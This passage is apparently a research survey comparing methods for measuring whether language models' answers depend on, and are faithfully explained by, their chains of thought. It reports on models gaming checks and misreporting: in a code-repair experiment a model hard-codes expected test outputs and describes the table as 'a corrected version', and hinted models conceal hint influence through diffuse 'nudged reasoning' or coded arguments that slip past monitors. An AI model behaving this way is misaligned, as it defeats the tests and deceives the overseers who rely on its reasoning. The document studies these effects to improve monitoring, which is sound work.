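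The scores also treat partial effects differently. A patch that lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't count in the lookup task, because the answer stays the same. It can count in the mediation index, but only if patching the control positions has a smaller effect. The two numbers therefore don't directly contradict each other. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues accept that the index can miss reasoning that the model read in an earlier layer.

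The methods' rankings of the models are harder to reconcile. Qwen3-1.7B has a mediation index of 0.0555, compared with zero for Qwen3-4B, but on the lookup task it depended less on its steps than the larger model did. Differences between the tasks might explain the reversal. The lookup results deserve more weight, because the index comes from 20 questions and has the problem of mismatched positions.

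### Which sentences matter most?

*Thought Anchors* compares the scores that attention blocking and resampling give to each pair of sentences within a trace. It measures agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two methods rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

The correlation averaged 0.20 over 20 traces (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27) and was positive in 19 of them. For sentences fewer than five apart, it averaged 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

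A third method only observes attention. It scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from later sentences, using the 16 attention heads that focus most narrowly on a few earlier sentences. Sentences with high scores tended to have larger effects on later text under resampling, with an average correlation of 0.22 (0.17 to 0.30). Attention weights alone don't show that a sentence influenced anything, so this agreement with an intervention is useful but weak evidence.

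*Thought Anchors* calls the correlations for attention blocking substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The noise is certainly large. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts from each point and found that testing each step separately produced many false positives. But noise probably doesn't fully explain why the correlations aren't higher. If the true correlation between the methods were 0.8 and only the resampling scores were noisy, about 94% of the variation in those scores would have to be noise to lower the observed correlation to 0.20.

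The methods may also disagree because only resampling includes influence that passes through new wording in the sentences in between. This would explain why the correlation is higher for nearby sentences, which have less text between them that can change.

The methods agree better about kinds of sentences. Plans and expressions of doubt scored high under resampling and received the most attention from the selected heads, while calculations received little. Forced answers gave a different order, in which calculations caused the largest shifts.

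### Commitment and verdict

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define two probabilities that help explain this difference. At any point in a trace, the commitment is the probability that the model would answer correctly if it had to answer immediately. The verdict is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Forced answers measure the commitment, and rollouts measure the verdict.

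Suppose a model is about to solve a problem that requires converting a number to decimal, with these invented probabilities:

| Point in the trace | Commitment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After the plan to convert the number | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After the calculation | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The plan raises the verdict by 0.60 and leaves the commitment where it was, because the model still can't give the answer on the spot. The calculation raises the commitment by 0.85 but the verdict by only 0.05, because a model with this plan was very likely to do the calculation anyway. Forced answering therefore ranks the calculation first, and resampling ranks the plan first. (*Thought Anchors* measures shifts in the whole distribution of answers, but the same reasoning applies.)

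Zhou and colleagues prove that the verdict has no predictable drift. Its average over all the ways the model might continue equals its present value:

E[Φₜ₊₁ | text up to t] = Φₜ,

where Φₜ is the verdict after step t. In the example, the model might write the plan with probability 0.25, and otherwise write something that lowers the verdict to 0.10. The average is then 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30, which is the verdict before the plan.

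The commitment πₜ can rise or fall predictably. When the trace ends, it equals the verdict, so

Φₜ − πₜ = the expected total of all the changes in the commitment that are still to come.

After the plan, this difference is 0.80. The model is on course to give the right answer but has yet to work it out.

Zhou and colleagues also separated the two probabilities experimentally, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They chose 90 points where a forced answer was correct and inserted a sentence saying that the model had made an error and giving a wrong value as the correct answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct in 32.2% of cases and gave the inserted value in 64.4%. When it continued reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

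The same inserted text has a large effect or almost none, depending on whether the experimenter forces an answer or lets the model continue. This affects comparisons between studies of altered text. Ye and colleagues cut the trace after the corrupted step and measured the answer immediately, while von Recum and colleagues let the model continue and found that it usually recovered. The two studies also used different models and problems, but their designs could produce opposite results even if the models and problems were the same.

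Without an inserted error, commitment and verdict differ little once the model has reached a correct answer. At 379 such points, chosen without regard to how the trace ended, letting the model continue lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. All four new continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of these points. Most of the disagreement between forced answers and resampling should therefore come from the part of the trace before the model reaches the answer.

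### Gradients, masks and an outside criterion

Two methods agree more when they are applied to the same small changes. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, compared integrated gradients with actual removal. They gave models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They then trained a small network to adjust the hidden states at every position in a layer halfway through the model, so that the model, given one prompt, would predict the next tokens as if it had been given the other.

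For each trace, they removed ten of these adjustments one at a time and measured how much worse the imitation became. The median rank correlation between this increase in error and the integrated-gradient scores was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Using only the size of the adjustment gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients improved the ranking, though less for DeepSeek.

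The choice of adjustments probably raised these correlations. Im and colleagues took the five adjustments with the largest gradient scores in the trace and drew another five at random, and such a mix is easier to rank than ten similar adjustments. The correlations are also for learned adjustments rather than sentences. When *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* used gradients to order the deletion of steps, the order was only slightly better than a random one.

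Measures taken without an intervention are worse at predicting an intervention's effect. Wang and colleagues compared sparse features in runs with and without reasoning. They split their cases at the median by how much the features overlapped between the runs and, separately, by how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the shared features. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median fall, against 50% expected by chance.

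Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so an outside standard would help. Jia and colleagues tested their measures against one, using GPQA questions with an added hint. They kept only the questions where the hint changed the model's answer, and had four language models judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A good measure should therefore give Qwen3-8B the better score.

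The two gradient shares gave the same ranking of the models. Qwen3-8B had a lower share on the prompt (Grad-DE) and a higher share on the chain (Grad-Nec). Its chains also left a separate reader less uncertain about the answer. KL-Nec, which measures how much the answer's distribution changes when the answer tokens can no longer attend to the chain, gave the opposite ranking.

A plausible explanation for the reversal is that the hint names an answer and stays in the prompt when the chain is blocked. A model that writes "the hint says B, so I will choose B" can also get B directly from the hint. It would then have a low KL-Nec even though it acknowledged the hint, as in the earlier cases where the question and the chain are each enough to produce the answer.

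The validation compares only one pair of models, so any measure has an even chance of ordering them correctly by luck. The differences were statistically significant across questions, but the models may differ on each measure for some reason other than openness about hints. Longer chains, for example, would also raise Grad-Nec. The test is stronger evidence against KL-Nec than for the gradient shares, because a measure that fails on such a clear difference is hard to trust on smaller ones.

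KL divergence has a further problem when the answer is almost certain. If a mask lowers an answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.9, with one alternative, the divergence is 0.10. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 is twice as large but gives only 0.08. For a nearly certain answer, the divergence is close to zero if the mask leaves the answer unchanged, but 6.9 if the mask reverses it by lowering its probability from 0.999 to 0.001. An average over many questions can therefore depend mainly on a few reversals. Jia and colleagues found KL-DE unstable in their code-repair model, so they treat the gradient shares as their main measures and the KL measures as a supplement.

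### Do the text edits agree among themselves?

When the edit stays the same, the choice of score has little effect on how the results rank. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares the fall in an answer's probability with the fall in its log-probability for early answering, filler, inserted mistakes and paraphrases. The rank correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.92 to 1.00.

The ordinary linear correlations were lower, at 0.67 to 0.85, because the fall in probability can't exceed 1. If one edit lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.01 and another lowers it from 0.99 to 0.0001, the falls are 0.98 and 0.99. In log-probability, they are 4.6 and 9.2. The two scores can therefore have different averages over many traces even when they rank the traces almost identically.

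Measures based on different edits agree less. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this through training in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several chains for each question, scored them with one measure and trained the model to prefer high-scoring chains. Then they checked whether the model's scores on the other measures rose too. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and the same four edits.

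When Sun and colleagues trained on one edit's score, the score for another edit rose in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the scores were unrelated, about 36 would rise on each dataset. They conclude that the edits capture different properties and aren't interchangeable. One reason to expect this is that a model scores well on the paraphrase test by keeping its answer, but on the other three by changing it.

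The study also included unlearning, which changes the model's parameters instead of the text. The researchers trained the model to forget the knowledge in one step of its chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed. Training on the score for one text edit raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, more often than it raised the scores for other edits. Training on the unlearning score raised the other measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA.

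These counts include very small gains. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler score raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training on the inserted-mistake score raised it by 0.010. Training can also change many aspects of a model's writing at once, so two scores may rise together even if they measure different things in a model without this training.

### The methods side by side

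The compute figures in this table are for a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*. A forward run is one pass of the network over existing text, without generating anything new.

| Method | What it changes | Sense of dependence measured | Access needed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Removes the rest of the trace | Which answer the model can give from what it has written so far | Ability to insert text into the reasoning | 144 short answers | Credits the model with an answer that it works out only when forced |
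| Corruption, with the rest rewritten | The content of a step | Whether different content leads to a different final answer | Ability to insert text into the reasoning | One continuation per edit | Too low if the model repairs or ignores the edit, too high if strange text confuses it |
| Deletion, with the rest kept | Removes one sentence | Whether the finished text still supports the answer without it | Probabilities for existing text | 144 forward runs | Misses a step that other text repeats |
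| Resampling | A sentence and everything after it | How a sentence changes where the reasoning is likely to end | Ability to insert text and continue many times | 14,400 rollouts | Gives no credit to a step that the model would always write |
| Activation patching | Hidden states at chosen positions and layers | Whether those states can produce the answer, or whether the answer needs them | The network's internals | One run per position and layer | Misses information that reaches the answer by another route |
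| Attention blocking | What later tokens can read | Direct influence with the text fixed | The network's internals | 144 forward runs | Misses redundant information, and KL scores vary with the model's certainty |
| Gradient attribution | Nothing, but it estimates the effect of tiny changes to embeddings | How sensitive the answer is near the original text | The network's internals | One forward run and one backward pass, or 50 of each for integrated gradients with 50 points | Close to zero when the answer is nearly certain, and misses influence on which words the model wrote |

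## Does a dependent answer mean that the reasoning is faithful?

The methods compared so far measure dependence, but someone who oversees a model by reading its chain of thought needs the chain to be faithful. Many researchers connect the two by assuming that, in faithful reasoning, the question influences the answer only through the chain. They therefore count a chain as faithful if changing it changes the answer, and as unfaithful otherwise. In *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this question-chain-answer structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

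### An accurate chain that the answer doesn't need

A chain of thought can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because both can come from the same earlier computation. On an easy question, a model may have the answer as soon as it has processed the question. The chain then explains how the answer follows, but the model would give the same answer without it. Such a chain can fail tests that remove or alter it, even though it correctly describes the computation.

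nostalgebraist compares the insertion of mistakes to a psychology experiment. The experimenter asks which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of the subject's voice and makes them say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The subject regains control just in time to finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". Saying "French" contradicts the words before it, and saying "Italian" is false. The test counts "French" as unfaithful, so a model can pass only by giving a wrong answer to a question it can easily get right.

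The comparison fits tests that insert mistakes into the trace on easy questions. It fits truncation less well, because truncation adds nothing false. It doesn't apply to problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

### A misleading chain that the answer does need

The scheme isn't sufficient either, because the text can influence the answer in ways a reader can't see. nostalgebraist gives the example of a chain that appears to argue for an answer on one ground but contains a coded argument on another. The invented program that adds ten to every Catalan number it writes is a simple case. A chain can also mislead without any code if an unmentioned factor influenced which arguments it contains.

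Macar and colleagues tested this with hints. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The model answered each question 100 times in both versions. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they picked by hand a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and then transplanted it:

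1. Cut the chain after one of its sentences.
2. Place the remaining text after the same question, without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat this for every sentence in the chain.

The new prompts don't contain the hint, so it can only influence the answer through the transplanted sentences. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain, without a large jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In their view, the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact the model recalls, how it presents the evidence and whether it rechecks its work. Across all their chains, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint. A monitor that looks for a lie may therefore find none, because the bias towards the hinted answer is slight and spread across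 the whole argument.

Some rise was bound to occur because Macar and colleagues chose only chains that ended in the hinted answer, and a nearly finished argument for B will usually lead to B whether or not a hint influenced it. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison, because their curves might rise just as gradually. Still, the transplanted text alone made the hinted answer more likely, even though it didn't mention the professor.

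Macar and colleagues found something similar in their résumé experiment with Qwen3-8B. The versions of each résumé differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a gender and an ethnicity. Models almost never mention these attributes in their chains of thought. Yet in a regression, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. This mediated effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The share may be too high, because the regression is based only on which sentences accompany a decision, and a sentence can accompany a decision without affecting it.

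### Does the chain admit the hint?

A hint also allows a more direct test of faithfulness, because the experimenter knows one thing that influenced the answer and can check the chain for an acknowledgment of it. Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment is difficult.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three automatic judges on the same 10,276 chains from 12 open models. In every chain, the model had switched to the hinted answer after seeing the hint. The first judge, a list of 38 text patterns such as "the professor suggested", classified 74.4% of the chains as acknowledging the hint. The second used the same patterns and added a panel of three language models, which voted on the chains that matched no pattern. This raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and its figure was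 69.7%.

| Type of hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to patterns and panel | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person suggests the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model supposedly gave the answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading code reveals the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
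| The answer comes from improper access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The largest disagreement concerned hints from a person. In 883 of these cases, only the patterns and panel found an acknowledgment, and in two others only Sonnet did. In a typical chain, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the problem, and says that it also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet doesn't, because the model presents its analysis as the reason for the answer. Sonnet was more lenient when the hint was in metadata, accepting vague phrases such as "expected format" as references to it.

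Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for judging faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a chain of thought that attributes the answer to independent analysis is probably wrong about how the model reached it. The looser reading may be enough for a monitor, which can investigate further once the chain of thought mentions the professor.

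The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. With the patterns and panel, Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models (98.9%) and OLMo-3.1-32B came ninth (71.9%). With Sonnet as the judge, Qwen3.5-27B came seventh (68.3%) and OLMo-3.1-32B came third (81.0%). The difference between them shifted by 39.7 percentage points, which is more than the 35.1 points that separated the two models in Jia and colleagues' test on hinted GPQA questions, although the use of four judges in that test gives some protection against such shifts. Sun and colleagues left hint admission out of their comparison of faithfulness measures because it is so sensitive to how researchers identify an acknowledgment.

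Young had no human labels to show which judge was most accurate. The 74.4% figure for the patterns alone is also uncertain, because the paper's separate rates for the five hint types imply an average of 81.9%, almost the same as with the panel. The disagreement between the panel and Sonnet doesn't depend on this figure.

A chain that omits a hint can still pass other tests. Zaman and Srivastava, who call such a chain incomplete, found that in some models more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other metrics. They argue that a short text has to leave out much of what happens in a network, and they found that models mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to write more. But the transplanted chains suggest a less reassuring explanation for why the tests disagree. If a hint affects the answer through the chain, then the answer depends on the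 chain, so the chain can pass a test of dependence because the hint shaped it.

### Erasing the knowledge behind a step

Editing the text of a chain can't show that the chain accurately describes the model's reasoning if the answer doesn't depend on that text. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduced the unlearning test, which might show this because it removes the knowledge in a step from the model instead of from the text. Suppose a chain includes the fact that Paris is in France. If the model uses this fact to answer, unlearning it should change the answer, whether the model reads the fact from the chain or recalls it directly.

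Sun and colleagues use two versions of the score. The first is 1 if unlearning at least one step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of steps for which unlearning changes the answer. If unlearning changes the answer for two of five steps, the scores are 1 and 0.4. The first version favors long chains. If unlearning a step had a 5% chance of changing the answer just by damaging the network, a chain of ten steps would score 1 in about 40% of cases.

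Unlearning can show that the model's answer depended on the knowledge in a step, but not that it depended on the written step itself. Sun and colleagues point out that the test also misses information that influenced the chain without appearing in it, so a chain biased by a professor's hint could still get a perfect score. The test suits recalled facts better than calculations, because a total computed for one problem isn't knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

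### Testing the metrics on models with known reasons

It is hard to tell which of these tests is right because nobody knows how an ordinary model reached its answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create cases in which they did know, by editing a model in two ways so that both versions would give the same answer for different reasons.

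One of their questions is "Is Rihanna a singer?" A model edited to treat her as a researcher should answer no, and so should a model edited to treat her as a lawyer. The explanation that she is a researcher is then faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. A good faithfulness metric should give the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one. The metric's diagnosticity is how often it does this:

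D = (number of pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher) / (number of pairs).

A metric that assigns graded scores at random gets 0.5.

The three other tasks follow the same plan. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". It can answer "France" because Paris is the capital. After an edit that gives France a different capital, it can still answer "France" because Paris is a French city. In the counting task, the model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is still two after an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture. The multi-hop task uses StrategyQA questions that require several facts.

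An earlier version of the paper gives the scores below for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with Qwen's score first in each cell. The first four metrics use the familiar text edits and measure how much the answer's probability changes. CC-SHAP compares each input token's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation, without editing the text.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
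|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

In this version, Zaman and Srivastava call paraphrasing the most reliable metric because it scored significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight tests. No metric did so on the multi-hop task. In the published version, they instead report that filler tokens perform best overall, though results vary across tasks and models. Later work follows the published ranking. In *CASE*, for example, Wang and colleagues use filler tokens and early answering as their main tests, citing the paper as evidence that these are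 among the most reliable. But those two metrics scored anywhere from 0.27 to 0.82 in the earlier version, so the paper is weak evidence that either can be trusted on a new model or task.

Some of the scores are too low to be due to chance. On the counting task, the filler metric gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score in almost three quarters of the pairs for Gemma. This may be because the metric uses the absolute size of the change in probability. An explanation that contradicts the edited facts may lower the probability of the model's answer. Replacing it with filler then raises the probability again, and this large increase is scored as a sign of faithfulness.

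Paraphrasing is scored in the opposite direction, so a small change earns a high score. In a separate test on counting with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, paraphrasing scored 0.94 and filler tokens 0.08. Both results would follow if the model's answer were more sensitive to changes in an unfaithful explanation than in a faithful one. Sun and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the signed fall in the answer's probability, so a rise no longer counts in a chain's favor.

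### Graded scores and doubtful edits

The original text-edit tests gave only yes-or-no scores. For Qwen on fact-checking, the diagnosticity of filler tokens was 0.008 with yes-or-no scores and 0.824 with graded scores. In the earlier version, graded scores did better for all four text edits on all four tasks.

Much of this difference comes from the formula, which counts a tie as a failure. Two explanations often get the same yes-or-no score. A metric that tied on 99% of pairs and never preferred the wrong explanation would have a diagnosticity of only 0.01. In the published version, graded scores are still generally more diagnostic, but they can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

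Some of the edits may also have failed. In the main tests, an edit is only a new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it. To check whether the edits worked, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It did for nearly all pairs in fact-checking, but for fewer than half in the analogy task, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on the analogy task may therefore be poor evidence that it measures faithfulness.

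When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's parameters instead of its prompt, the fact-checking score fell from 0.82 to 0.46 for filler tokens and from 0.75 to 0.48 for early answering. They report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the results of the two editing methods. The agreement looks stronger because these correlations include yes-or-no metrics that score near zero under both methods.

Most of the tests also use explanations constructed to match the edits rather than the model's own. With Qwen's own explanations, filler tokens scored 0.48 on fact-checking and early answering scored 0.50. In the analogy and counting tasks, the model's explanations often didn't mention the edited facts, so it was less clear which explanation should count as faithful.

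### Training models to rely on the chain

If dependence and faithfulness go together, training a model to rely more on its chain should also make the chain more revealing. Jia and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning. They left the sampling and the rewards unchanged and modified the update of the model's parameters in four ways:

- Update mask: during the update, the answer's tokens can't attend to the question.
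- Gradient mask: the answer's tokens can attend to the question, but the gradient can't flow back through that attention.
- CoT gradient: only positions in the chain contribute directly to the change in the parameters.
- FACT: a small disturbance to the question's hidden states makes it harder for the model to rely on them.

They first trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems with the hint "A Stanford professor guessed", followed by a number that was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach 75% accuracy by copying the hint. With standard training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its chains rarely contained the hinted number. All four modifications made the number appear in the chain much more often. CoT gradient also gave much higher accuracy when the hint was wrong, so it seems to have reduced the copying as well as making it visible in the chain.

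Jia and colleagues then changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the chain, and measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers. They combined the two shifts into one score:

(KL for the chain − KL for the prompt) / (KL for the chain + KL for the prompt).

A score of 1 means that only the number in the chain matters, and −1 means that only the number in the prompt does. The score became increasingly negative under standard training. With CoT gradient and the two masks, it stayed near zero or above, while FACT improved it less consistently. Changing the hinted number in the chain therefore also affected the answer.

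The second task was to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing tests that the model could see. Gemma 3 4B soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because it often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. After standard training, the table almost never appeared in the chain of thought, and gradient mask was no better. The other three methods made it appear much more often, CoT gradient most consistently, but none of them stopped the cheating. Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 12-billion-parameter model.

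For the third test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The models from standard training and CoT gradient followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. But as standard training went on, the model acknowledged the hint in fewer and fewer of its chains of thought for hint-following answers. With CoT gradient, the model eventually acknowledged the hint at least implicitly in about 90% of these chains, and the rate of explicit acknowledgment held steady.

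Shortcuts therefore became more visible in the text, usually without becoming less common. It is less certain how much the chains explained. In the arithmetic task, a chain counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hinted number. That number is also the correct answer in three quarters of the problems, so a chain also counts if the model ignores the hint and calculates correctly. In the programming task, a chain counts as revealing the shortcut if it contains the table. One such chain discusses badly formatted input and then introduces the table as "a corrected version". A reader who examines the code can catch the cheating, but the surrounding text misdescribes it. A model can easily make its answer depend on the chain by copying the planned answer there, without explaining why it chose that answer.

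In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues go further in training for dependence by including examples in which the question stays the same, the chain argues for a different answer, and the model has to give that answer. This amounts to training the subject of nostalgebraist's experiment to say "Italian". They report an average relative improvement of 37% in faithfulness over the strongest competing methods, on tests such as filler tokens, early answering and swapped chains. Those tests measure the dependence that the training rewards, so the improvement doesn't show that the chains describe the models' reasons more accurately.
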